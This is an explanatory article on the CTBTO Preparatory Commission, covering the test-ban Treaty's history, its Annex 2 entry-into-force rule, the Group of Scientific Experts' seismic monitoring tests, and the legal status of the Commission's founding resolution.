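# The CTBTO Preparatory Commission: running a treaty body before its treaty enters into force

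## The test-ban treaty and the commission that prepares for it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, and it opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. By late 2026, 188 States had signed it and 179 had ratified it. It is still not in force because 44 particular States must all ratify it first, and nine of them have not.

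Until the Treaty enters into force, an interim organization in Vienna prepares for it. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, publicly known as the CTBTO, dates from November 1996. It has a staff, a budget and a worldwide network of measuring stations, most of which already work. The Treaty could have entered into force as early as September 1998, so the preparation has now run 28 years past the first possible date. It is still unclear whether this work has brought the Treaty closer to entering into force or made it easier to do without.

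### What the Treaty bans

Under Article I, each State that joins the Treaty promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and must not encourage or help anyone else to carry one out, as Xanthe Hall explains in *30 years later* (2026), an article for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The words "any other" also rule out civilian nuclear explosions, such as one to dig a canal.

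The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size in every environment, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already outlawed tests in the air, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. The CTBT extends the ban to underground tests.

The ban covers only nuclear explosions, however. A State may still run computer simulations and carry out hydrodynamic tests, which use ordinary explosives to study how a warhead's parts behave under compression, and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Critics in 1996 thought this undermined the purpose of the Treaty, which CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes as constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons and ending the development of new types. According to Hall,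 they also complained that the Treaty froze each nuclear power at the level it had reached. The two complaints are connected because a State that has carried out hundreds of tests can use the data in its simulations, while a newcomer has no such data.

### From Geneva to the General Assembly

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where a limited group of States drafts arms control treaties. The UN General Assembly had voted unanimously in late 1993 to have the Conference negotiate the treaty, and negotiations began in January 1994. Hall dates serious progress to 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. China and France then strained the talks by announcing that they needed some final tests before they could stop testing.

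In the summer of 1996 the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, presented a final draft. Some delegations objected that it contained no direct commitment to further disarmament. Others warned that the rule on entry into force would put the Treaty at risk. Supporters answered that even an imperfect text would create a legal norm that governments could use to stigmatise testing.

Most members supported the Treaty, but the Conference works by consensus, so a single member can block a text. India in particular blocked this one, and the negotiations ended in August without agreement. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the Treaty to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Hall calls this unusual, since disarmament treaties had normally passed in the Conference that negotiated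 them.

The Assembly's resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to open the Treaty for signature as soon as possible, and he did so two weeks later. President Bill Clinton signed first, and representatives of 70 other States signed that day, including those of Britain, China, France and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Clinton used the pen John F. Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Fiji became the first State to ratify, on 10 October.

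The vote in New York saved the text, but India voted against the treaty, which cannot enter into force without it. India has still not signed.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A State normally joins a treaty of this kind in two steps, signature and then ratification. Signing expresses support for the text and an intention to ratify, but does not yet bind the State to the treaty's obligations. Under general treaty law, the State must still avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose (its central aims) while ratification is pending.

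Ratification is a State's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. In many countries the legislature must approve first. President Clinton signed the CTBT in 1996, for example, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. A State completes ratification by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the Treaty's official records as its depositary.

A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on the States that have ratified it. Until the test-ban treaty does so, even States that have ratified it are not bound by the ban itself.

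Many treaties enter into force once a certain number of States have ratified, whichever States those are. The CTBT names them. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 States in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, and no earlier than two years after it opened for signature, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* summarises the clause. The drafters put a State on the list if it met two conditions:

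- It formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament.
- It appeared in at least one of two lists from the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of States with nuclear power reactors (as of April 1996) and one of States with research reactors (as of December 1995).

This formula produced an unexpected mix of countries. The full list, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996)*, includes Bangladesh, Congo, Peru and Vietnam as well as the United States and Russia.

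The reasons for the treaty's entry-into-force conditions must partly be inferred. A reactor is a rough sign of nuclear know-how, and the formula covered the States that mattered most: the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A ban without the last four would have restricted the established powers while leaving possible rivals free to test. By most accounts, Britain, China and Russia pressed hardest for the rule for that reason. A technical formula also had the diplomatic advantage of not singling out any State.

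The drawback was that each of the 44 states could block the Treaty's entry into force simply by not ratifying it. The warning that delegations gave in 1996 has proved right so far. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a review of the Treaty's thirty years in the Russian daily Kommersant, notes that 179 ratifications would be more than enough to bring the great majority of other treaties into force.

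The Treaty's amendment procedure cannot be used to shorten the list of States whose ratification is required before the Treaty enters into force, because only States Parties, the States then bound by it, can amend it. Even afterwards, one negative vote from a State Party would defeat an amendment. Article XIV does provide for a conference of the ratifying States, which may decide by consensus on measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. These conferences have met every second year since 1999. More than 86 States attended the one in September 2023, and the fourteenth took place in New York in September 2025. In practice, they issue a declaration calling on the missing States to join and choose coordinators to keep pressing for ratification.

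### Who is in and who is missing

Tonga, the latest State to join, completed its ratification on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Every Pacific State has now ratified, which matters in a region where several powers tested nuclear weapons. Kommersant's short explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") gives the same totals for late 2026 and reports that 35 of the 44 Annex 2 States have ratified.

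The nine missing States differ in how far they went:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew the ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Six of the nine Annex 2 States whose ratifications are missing have signed the treaty. Published counts sometimes disagree, nearly always because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Texts from before that year correctly give eight missing States. Kommersant's anniversary review still lists Russia among 36 Annex 2 ratifiers before it mentions the withdrawal, while the Commission's own figure excludes Russia.

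Papua New Guinea ratified the Treaty between the 2023 and 2025 conferences, and Tonga followed in 2026. Their ratifications widen support for the Treaty but do not bring entry into force any closer, because neither country is an Annex 2 State.

### The Commission and the system it builds

The Treaty requires a verification system that works from the first day the ban applies. Building one takes longer than the 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force. The signatory States therefore met in New York on 19 November 1996 and created the Preparatory Commission by resolution, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The Commission first met the next day. Its two tasks are to prepare the verification system and to promote signature and ratification of the Treaty.

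A State automatically becomes a member of the Commission when it signs the treaty, whether or not it ratifies. China, Russia and the United States are therefore members, while India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed, are not. The members form the plenary body that decides policy.

The Provisional Technical Secretariat does the Commission's daily work under an Executive Secretary, currently Robert Floyd. It opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, after the Commission had concluded a host agreement with Austria. In July 2025 it had 340 staff from 92 countries.

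The verification system that the Secretariat is preparing has three main parts. One is the International Monitoring System, a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, the Commission had certified that 293 of the stations met the technical specifications.

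The International Data Centre in Vienna receives and processes the measurements and distributes data and analyses to the member States. It already does this, although the Treaty is not yet in force, in what the Commission calls provisional operation.

On-site inspection is the last resort, in which an international team would search the place where a State may have set off an explosion. Inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, so for now the Commission rehearses them. In a late-2026 interview with Kommersant, Floyd described a large exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries (Черненко, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

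The Treaty also includes a procedure for States to ask each other to explain suspicious events, and some confidence-building measures. These depend on governments talking to each other and require much less to be built in advance.

### Why the Commission calls itself the CTBTO

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is the permanent body that the Treaty will create when it enters into force, so strictly it does not exist yet. The Commission's full name describes a body that prepares for that organization. The *Annual Report 2025* distinguishes the two once, by calling the future body "the CTBTO proper", but elsewhere it uses the abbreviation for the Commission and the people around it. The press release on Tonga, which appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), omits the preparatory part of the name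 and calls Floyd the Executive Secretary of the Organization.

Convenience is probably the main reason for using the short name, since the full name is about ten words long and already contains it. The short name also sounds permanent, which may help a little when the Secretariat asks a government for money or for land for a station.

Using "the CTBTO" for both the Commission and the permanent organization blurs some differences between them. The permanent organization would have a conference of States Parties, an Executive Council of 51 members and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. A State Party could request an inspection, the Council would review the findings, and a State that broke the ban could lose its rights as a member. The Commission has none of these powers because the ban is not yet in force. In careful usage, "the Commission" is the body now working in Vienna,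 and "the CTBTO" is the organization that will replace it.

### Timeline, 1976 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government scientists, starts designing test-ban monitoring in Geneva |
| January 1994 | Negotiations on the Treaty begin in the Conference on Disarmament |
| August 1996 | The Conference fails to reach consensus |
| 10 September 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Treaty by 158 votes to 3 |
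| 24 September 1996 | The Treaty opens for signature, and 71 States sign |
| 19 November 1996 | The States that have signed create the Preparatory Commission |
| 17 March 1997 | The Provisional Technical Secretariat starts work in Vienna |
| 1998 | India and Pakistan carry out nuclear tests |
| 1999 | The first Article XIV conference meets, and the US Senate rejects the Treaty |
| 2000 | Russia ratifies |
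| 2006 to 2017 | North Korea carries out nuclear tests |
| 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification |
| 7 July 2026 | Tonga becomes the 179th State to ratify |
| Late 2026 | The Commission rehearses an on-site inspection in Namibia, its first full field exercise since 2014 |

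## Scientific work before the negotiations: the Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

Government scientists started designing a monitoring system in Geneva in 1976, more than seventeen years before negotiations on the Treaty began. When the Secretariat opened in Vienna in 1997, a trial version was already running near Washington. The Commission inherited the design, the trial and many of the people involved.

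### The problem with underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, and one in the sea makes sound waves that travel far, so both are fairly easy to detect. A deep underground explosion can trap its debris, so that other countries can detect only the vibrations it sends through the ground, called seismic waves. Earthquakes produce these too, so anyone monitoring a ban on underground tests must pick up weak signals from far away and tell explosions from earthquakes.

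From the start, scientists and officials disagreed about how well seismic monitoring could work. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test in Nevada in September 1957, and its Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 400 km away. Seismologists protested, and the agency raised the figure to 3,700 km. Console (2025) points out in *The GSE Story* that even the new figure was doubtful, because it depended on a recording from Alaska that showed many other signals of similar size on the same day.

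In July 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva, where the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. It would have identified about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, since any of them might have been a secret test. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such cases a year and the United States about 100. Nobody built the network, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground testing legal.

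Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden submitted working papers on the subject in March 1976, and other governments, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States, followed with technical papers within weeks.

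### Mandate and members

The Geneva disarmament conference, the predecessor of the Conference on Disarmament, set up the group on 22 July 1976. Its official title did not mention nuclear weapons or a test ban. It referred only to considering how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, which include earthquakes as well as explosions.

The mandate was similarly narrow. The scientists had to choose a worldwide network from existing and planned seismic stations and specify the communication links between stations and data centres. They also had to work out the facilities and procedures needed to locate and identify seismic events, and the costs. Diplomats were left to decide whether to ban testing and how much certainty a government should demand before agreeing to a ban. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief from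 a London organisation that studies treaty verification, describes the group's research agenda as unconnected to political negotiations, although its mandate came from a political body.

The restriction made it easy to take part. A government could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding that it wanted a ban or that anyone could verify one. Twenty-one members of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, both German States, India and Pakistan. Six non-member countries, such as Norway and Australia, came by invitation. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country at the first session in August 1976, and the Soviet Union joined within the following year. By 1986 a Chinese expert was also attending.

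The group reported to the conference after its sessions and delivered longer reports when it finished a stage of design or testing. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired it until his death in November 1982. The members then unanimously elected Dahlman, who chaired it until the end. Frode Ringdal, who also directed the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR for most of that time, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

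*Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), the report of a conference at Wilton Park, a British venue for diplomatic meetings, credits the group's progress partly to mandates that did not need renewing every year. Because the work was slow, it helped that members could plan several years ahead and remember what they had already tried.

### The 1984 test: exchanging measurements

The group's early design divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a few measured parameters for each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and main frequency. Level II was mainly waveforms, the full recordings of ground motion. Stations would report Level I routinely and send Level II only when another country asked about a particular event.

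This division suited the technology of the 1970s. At each station, an analyst read the day's recordings by eye and measured the signals. A national centre put these measurements into a standard bulletin and sent it by telex over the network that weather services used to exchange observations. Telex carried about 80 bits per second. That was enough to send measurements of the ten or more signals a station typically detected in a day, but waveforms were many orders of magnitude larger.

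In its first large test, in 1984, the group exchanged Level I data, mostly over the weather network. Experimental data centres then analysed the reports, which mainly concerned natural earthquakes. The test became known as GSETT-1, the first Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test.

The main weakness was that a centre receiving only parameters could not check the data. Each parameter was one analyst's reading of a signal, and the centre could not verify that reading or find a faint signal the analyst had overlooked. This mattered little for a large earthquake that many stations had recorded. But the stations nearest a small suspected explosion might belong to the State under suspicion, and other countries would have had to trust its analysts.

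Sending waveforms would solve much of this problem, because scientists anywhere could remeasure the signal themselves. In August 1986, the month the group reported on its test, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data. The offer was striking because the Soviet government had long resisted foreign monitoring on its territory.

### The 1991 test: exchanging waveforms

In the late 1980s the group worked on a new design in which several international data centres would share the analysis. It tested the idea in 1991 with centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The choice of cities probably helped politically, since neither side in the Cold War had to depend on a centre run by the other.

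The 1991 test, GSETT-2, included measured parameters and waveforms, sent over much faster links, some by satellite. The daily volume reached 3.1 megabytes, while a telex line running continuously would have carried less than one megabyte a day. The finished monitoring system now handles about 36 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times the 1991 volume.

Faster links also weakened the case for several centres. If four centres analyse the same signals, someone has to reconcile their results. A single centre avoids this, but every State must then trust it. For its next test the group chose a single international centre and had it collect data in real time, so that the centre no longer depended on what national analysts chose to report.

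### The prototype data centre near Washington

The third test, GSETT-3, began in January 1995 and was the most ambitious. The plan was to use 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, along with data from national centres. More than 50 countries took part by operating stations, supplying data and bulletins, or sending staff. The Prototype International Data Centre in Arlington was central to the test and operated without interruption from January 1995 to February 2000.

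The analysis at Arlington had several steps:

- Computers searched the incoming recordings for signals that stood out from the background.
- They matched signals from different stations that seemed to come from the same event, and calculated its place, depth and strength.
- Analysts checked and corrected the results.
- The centre sent out a reviewed bulletin every day, within the deadlines that would apply once the Treaty was in force.

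The bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events, an average of more than 50 a day. The US Geological Survey's earthquake centre and the International Seismological Centre both used them to improve their own bulletins.

The prototype opened with seismic data only, and its developers added functions every few months. It eventually drew on more than 200 facilities, including some that recorded sound or radioactivity. A visiting scientist programme brought in people from many countries to build, run and evaluate the centre. This helped make a facility on American soil acceptable as an international one and trained staff for the permanent centre.

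### From the test to the Treaty and the Commission

The group planned its third test at a workshop in Sicily in November 1993 and reported on the plans to the negotiating committee in March 1994, two months after the talks began. The test started a year into the negotiations, so for the last year and a half of the talks, diplomats were drafting rules for a network that their own scientists were already operating.

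The Treaty adopted the main features of that design. It provides for one International Data Centre and for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, somewhat fewer primary stations and more auxiliary ones than the test plan. The negotiators added three other networks, modelled on the seismic one, to detect sound in water, sound in air and radioactivity.

On-site inspection was much harder to prepare in this way. According to the Wilton Park report, the scientists could not separate it from politics, because it would bring foreign teams onto a State's territory. Inspectors look at what a government has chosen to hide, whereas seismic stations record signals that arrive from elsewhere. The technical groundwork therefore settled less of this part of the Treaty, leaving more for the negotiators to resolve.

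The group held its final meeting in August 1996, while GSETT-3 was still under way. When the signatory States created the Commission that November, they instructed it in the founding resolution to take over the test without interruption. If the test had stopped, the national institutes that ran the stations and paid many of the specialists might have moved on to other work.

The handover took several years. The Arlington centre kept operating until February 2000, and its developers sent the software to Vienna in a series of releases, the last in early 2002. Many of the analysts and engineers trained in Arlington later supported the Commission's work. Console recalls that many members of the Group of Scientific Experts became staff of the Secretariat or delegates to the Commission's working group on verification. Dahlman headed that working group from 1996 to 2006, according to CTBTO.

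### Did the scientists make the Treaty possible?

Supporters of the group give it much of the credit. In a brief, VERTIC argues that it kept the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. VERTIC also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which is an overstatement because the Geneva conference was also working on a chemical weapons ban in the 1980s. Dahlman argues more modestly that scientists can do useful preparatory work before negotiations start, or even before governments have promised to negotiate.

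Judging by the dates, politics decided when the Treaty came. By 1984 the group had a design and had tested part of it, but governments did not start negotiating for another ten years, after the Cold War had ended. No discovery in seismology explains why States that had put off a ban for so long agreed in 1993 to discuss one.

There is also evidence that the technical obstacle was smaller than governments claimed. The United States had paid for NORSAR, a large array of seismic instruments in Norway, for use in verifying a comprehensive test ban. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet records of past tests and found that it had registered them all, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The United States therefore already had a powerful means of detecting tests, but most other governments did not, and the group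 offered them data they could examine for themselves.

There is a stronger case that the science sped up the drafting. The negotiators took about two and a half years to finish a text that included a worldwide monitoring system. Participants at Wilton Park thought the scientific work had brought the Treaty about sooner, although some stressed that technical work can only go so far without negotiations. They contrasted this experience with the failed attempt to add verification to the ban on biological weapons, where the negotiating group had too broad a mandate and governments gave the matter low priority. The comparison is only suggestive, because making a biological weapon produces no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion.

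The scientists had also reduced the scope for technical disagreement. In 1958 the two sides could argue over whether 20 or 100 events a year would need inspection. By 1994 experts from both had spent years working with the same data. It is hard to say how much time the scientists saved, because much of the testimony comes from members of the group, who had reason to think well of it. Their contribution to the Commission is easier to see, because the Commission began with a working data centre, tested software and experienced staff.

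### A similar group for nuclear disarmament

Several governments have since tried to repeat the approach for the harder problem of verifying that a State has dismantled its nuclear weapons. In April 2017 VERTIC met researchers, diplomats and officials at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria to discuss a new expert group. Participants agreed that scientists could prepare useful methods while political conditions were poor, though this would mean studying many kinds of materials, equipment and facilities, some of them highly secret.

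Two groups of governmental experts at the United Nations then considered the idea. The second met in 2022 and 2023 and included experts from all five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India and Pakistan. *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) records that this group could not agree on whether a scientific group was worth creating. Supporters, led by Brazil's expert, wanted to collect knowledge, find the gaps in it and let more States take part. Opponents thought it premature to develop methods without a treaty to verify. Some also doubted that experts could contribute much without access to classified weapon designs.

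The experts disagreed about where such a group should meet. Some preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because the test-ban scientists had worked there. Others suggested Vienna, objecting that the Conference had negotiated nothing for more than two decades.

Brazil and Norway continued to press for the group. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with one abstention, to adopt *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a resolution that began a year of consultations. Noel Stott reported in VERTIC's bulletin in July 2025 that several participants at those meetings had named the test-ban group as a model. In its written reply, Russia emphasised that the earlier experts had not agreed on the value of working out verification methods in advance.

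Supporters also won the next vote, in late 2025, by 170 to 2 with 2 abstentions. The resolution set up a group of 21 members who serve in a personal capacity, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). By October 2026 the United Nations had chosen the 21 experts, PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* reported from the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the committee that the experts would examine possible approaches to nuclear verification.

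The new group has a narrower base than the test-ban group, to which any member or observer State of the Geneva conference could send scientists. Governments also paid for the stations and data centres that the test-ban group needed. Its members could practise on earthquakes, which happen every day and are not secret, whereas experts on warhead dismantlement have to rely largely on staged exercises. Some of the governmental experts in 2023 doubted that these exercises were much use as preparation for negotiations.

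## The legal basis: an international organization created by a resolution

The Group of Scientific Experts needed no legal status of its own, because governments ran the stations and paid the scientists. The Commission had to hire staff, buy instruments and install them in dozens of countries, so it needed the legal capacity to act in its own name. An organization normally gets that capacity from its founding treaty, but the CTBT was not in force, so the signatory States gave the Commission legal capacity in its founding resolution of 19 November 1996 (CTBT/MSS/RES/1). Some legal texts date the resolution 17 October, the date of the United Nations' *Draft resolution establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

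### The 22 paragraphs

The resolution's operative text is an annex of 22 paragraphs, followed by an appendix listing verification tasks. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) reproduces both.

| Paragraphs | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Purpose, first session, seat, members | The Commission prepares for the Treaty's implementation and for the first conference of States Parties. Every State that signs is a member. |
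| 5 and 6 | Money and decisions | Signatories share the costs and try to decide by consensus. |
| 7 | Legal standing | The Commission is an international organization and can make agreements. |
| 8 | Organs and staff | It elects a chairman, appoints an Executive Secretary, sets up the Secretariat and adopts financial rules, including an independent audit. |
| 9 to 12 | The future organization | It drafts the first conference's agenda, a first-year budget, staff rules and model agreements. |
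| 13 to 17 | Verification | It prepares the monitoring system, inspections and confidence-building measures. |
| 18 | Ratification | It gives signatories legal and technical advice if they ask. |
| 19 to 21 | Closing down | It writes a final report, hands over its assets and ceases to exist. |
| 22 | Immunities | The host State grants what the Commission, its staff and delegates need to work independently. |

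Most of this is a work plan for a body that its founders expected to be short-lived. Paragraph 2 required the UN Secretary-General to convene the first session within 60 days of the fiftieth signature. More than 50 States signed on the opening day, which made the deadline 23 November, and the Commission met on 20 November.

Paragraphs 13 to 15 contain the core of the mandate. Paragraph 13 requires the Commission to make "all necessary preparations" for the verification system to work when the Treaty enters into force, and to report on the system's readiness to the first conference of States Parties. Under paragraph 14, the Commission supervises the development and testing of the monitoring network and the data centre and, until they are formally commissioned, their "provisional operation as necessary". That phrase is the legal basis for the network's daily work. Paragraph 15, which covers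 on-site inspection, does not provide for provisional operation. Under it, the Commission drafts a manual and an equipment list, develops training, and buys and tests equipment.

The Commission treats promoting the Treaty as a main duty, but under paragraph 18 of the resolution its task is only to follow the ratification process and to advise signatories that request help. The resolution contains no explicit instruction to campaign for the Treaty or to lobby States that have not signed. This wider role developed in practice, and it fits the Commission's purpose of preparing for the Treaty to be in force.

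### How a resolution could create a legal person

An organization has legal personality when it can hold rights and duties in its own name. It can then conclude treaties, own property and bring claims. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations had international legal personality, although the UN Charter does not expressly grant it. The Court reasoned that the member States had given the organization tasks it could not carry out without it.

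States have often set up a temporary body for the period between agreeing on an organization's statute and bringing it into force. The United Nations had one in 1945 and 1946, the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and 1957, and the chemical weapons organization from 1993. Derhami (2025), in *An Analysis of the Preparatory Commission in International Law*, explains that the agreement creating such a body is usually separate from the statute and needs no further national approval. The founding document of the World Health Organization's interim commission, for example, took effect for each State as soon as it signed. A second treaty needing ratification would have delayed preparations that had to start straight away.

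Whether such a body is a separate legal person depends on its founding text and on how it behaves. Derhami lists the usual features of an international organization: an agreement between States, a constitution, organs separate from the members, a basis in international law, and a membership made up mainly of States. The test-ban Commission has all of them, and paragraph 7 of its founding text expressly gives it "standing as an international organization". Bauer and O'Reilly, two officials of the Secretariat, note in a 2016 chapter that the Treaty mentions the Preparatory Commission in several places and presupposes its existence. They treat the Commission as an organization under international law, separate from the future CTBTO.

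Lawyers disagree about where an international organization's legal personality comes from. Some look for an express grant by the founding States, others for an organ that can make its own decisions, and others for powers implied by the organization's tasks. The Commission meets all three tests. In 2006, for instance, it decided to provide its data to tsunami warning centres, although the resolution does not mention tsunamis. But Derhami considers the legal status of preparatory commissions in general to be unclear, partly because the International Court of Justice has never ruled on it.

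### Is the resolution binding?

The Commission's legal personality does not settle whether the resolution binds the member States. If the resolution is binding, a State that refuses to pay its share or to recognise the Commission breaks international law. If it is only a political commitment, such a State breaks a promise, and its officials may say they have no legal basis for granting tax exemptions or immunities. The Commission has occasionally encountered this second view. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, wrote in 2002 that the resolution was a political document that parliaments did not have to review.

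The Commission's lawyers replied in a legal opinion that the United Nations published in its *Juridical Yearbook* for 2012. They began with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties and defines a treaty as a written agreement between States under international law, "whatever its particular designation". The text can therefore be a treaty even though it is called a resolution. The French jurist Michel Virally had already written that a conference resolution founding an organization could count as an agreement in simplified form. Anthony Aust, a British authority on treaties, considered this particular resolution a supplementary treaty to the CTBT.

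The lawyers also argued from the wording that the text was binding. It uses "shall" throughout, makes membership automatic and takes away the vote of a State that is a year late in paying, whereas a non-binding text would have invited States to take part. They conceded that the drafters had not all agreed on this. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who later became the Commission's first Executive Secretary, prepared the text in Geneva. By one account, at least one State objected that "shall" was wrong for a document meant to be political. The other States kept the word, and the lawyers inferred that the final text should prevail over one government's reservations.

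They found support in two decisions of the International Court of Justice. In 1962 the Court treated the League of Nations mandate for South West Africa as an agreement with the character of a treaty, although the mandate took the form of a League Council resolution. In 1994 it ruled that Bahrain was bound by the signed minutes of a meeting with Qatar, even though Bahrain's foreign minister said he had intended only a political understanding.

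The last part of the argument relied on State practice. By 2012, 43 States had concluded agreements or arrangements with the Commission about monitoring stations, and members had registered 17 of these with the United Nations as international agreements. Britain had printed the resolution in its official treaty series. Even the States that called the resolution political had accredited permanent missions to the Commission and sent representatives to its meetings, which the lawyers thought would be impossible if the Commission were not a full international organization.

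That last inference is weak, because States can attend and pay out of political commitment alone. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) rests on political documents, and its member States have never agreed that it has legal personality, but they send permanent delegations and pay fixed shares of its budget. The agreements that States have registered are better evidence, because a government is unlikely to register a treaty with a body that it thinks cannot make one.

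The resolution also lacks the signatures and the clauses on entry into force and settling disputes that one would expect in a treaty, and the States did not register it with the United Nations. The lawyers answered the point about registration by saying that the requirement exists to prevent secret treaties and that this text was public. Under the UN Charter, however, a State cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

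Consent is another difficulty, especially for States that joined later. They had no part in adopting the resolution and became members by signing the Treaty. If the resolution is binding, signing immediately obliged them to pay, although it did not yet bind them to the test ban. This is sensible, since it was public that signing brought membership. But it means a government could take on a lasting financial obligation before its parliament had voted on the Treaty.

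On balance, the lawyers' reading of the text is stronger, especially on paragraphs 4, 5 and 7. Their further claim that refusing to cooperate would breach signatories' general duty not to defeat the Treaty is more doubtful, because that duty is vague and missing one payment would hardly defeat a treaty. Asada took a middle position. He saw the resolution as political but thought the Treaty's requirement that the verification system be ready at entry into force should have legal effect before then. On that view, States must help prepare the system whatever the status of the resolution.

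The question has had limited consequences so far. The legal opinion treated the problems as matters for each government to solve in its own legal system. The Commission also cannot easily obtain a ruling. The Treaty will let its Conference and Executive Council ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions if the General Assembly authorises them (NUS Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996), but the resolution gives the Commission no such power.

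### Agreements with Austria, the UN and other States

The Commission used its legal standing at its first session, from 20 to 22 November 1996, when it adopted a host country agreement with Austria. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *First CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting* (1996), which reprints the UN press release, the members then ran out of time and postponed the first budget and the choice of an Executive Secretary to a resumed session in Geneva in March 1997. The Commission therefore had an agreement with its host before it had a head, a budget or any staff. Austria published the agreement as a treaty.

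An agreement of this kind protects an organization from its host. Immunity typically keeps local courts from hearing cases against the organization and local police from entering its premises without permission. Without these protections, a host government could pressure an organization that reports on other States' conduct or the host's own.

Paragraph 22 places this obligation only on the host country. Elsewhere the Commission has to arrange its privileges State by State, usually in a facility agreement on monitoring stations or an agreement on a particular workshop or exercise. These agreements apply the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, adapted to the Commission, and allow it, for example, to import a seismometer without paying customs duty. Many earlier preparatory bodies did not have this problem because they existed only briefly and drafted documents in one city.

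The Commission also needed a treaty to govern its relations with the United Nations, because it is not part of the UN. In 1999 the UN General Assembly described it as having "the status of an international organization" and asked for a formal agreement. Kofi Annan and Hoffmann signed it, under the title *Agreement to Regulate the Relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission*, on 26 May 2000, and the Assembly approved it on 15 June. In it, the UN recognises that the 1996 resolution gives the Commission legal standing. Each side may attend the other's meetings without a vote and propose items for its agenda. The Commission's officials may travel on the UN's passport, the laissez-passer, in States that accept it for them. NTI compares the Commission's place at UN meetings with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization, both of which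 rest on treaties in force.

The recognition matters because the General Assembly includes States that have never signed the CTBT, but it does not oblige those States to treat the Commission as a legal person in their own courts. The Commission has also concluded agreements with the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO and several other bodies, according to CTBTO's *Legal Resources*.

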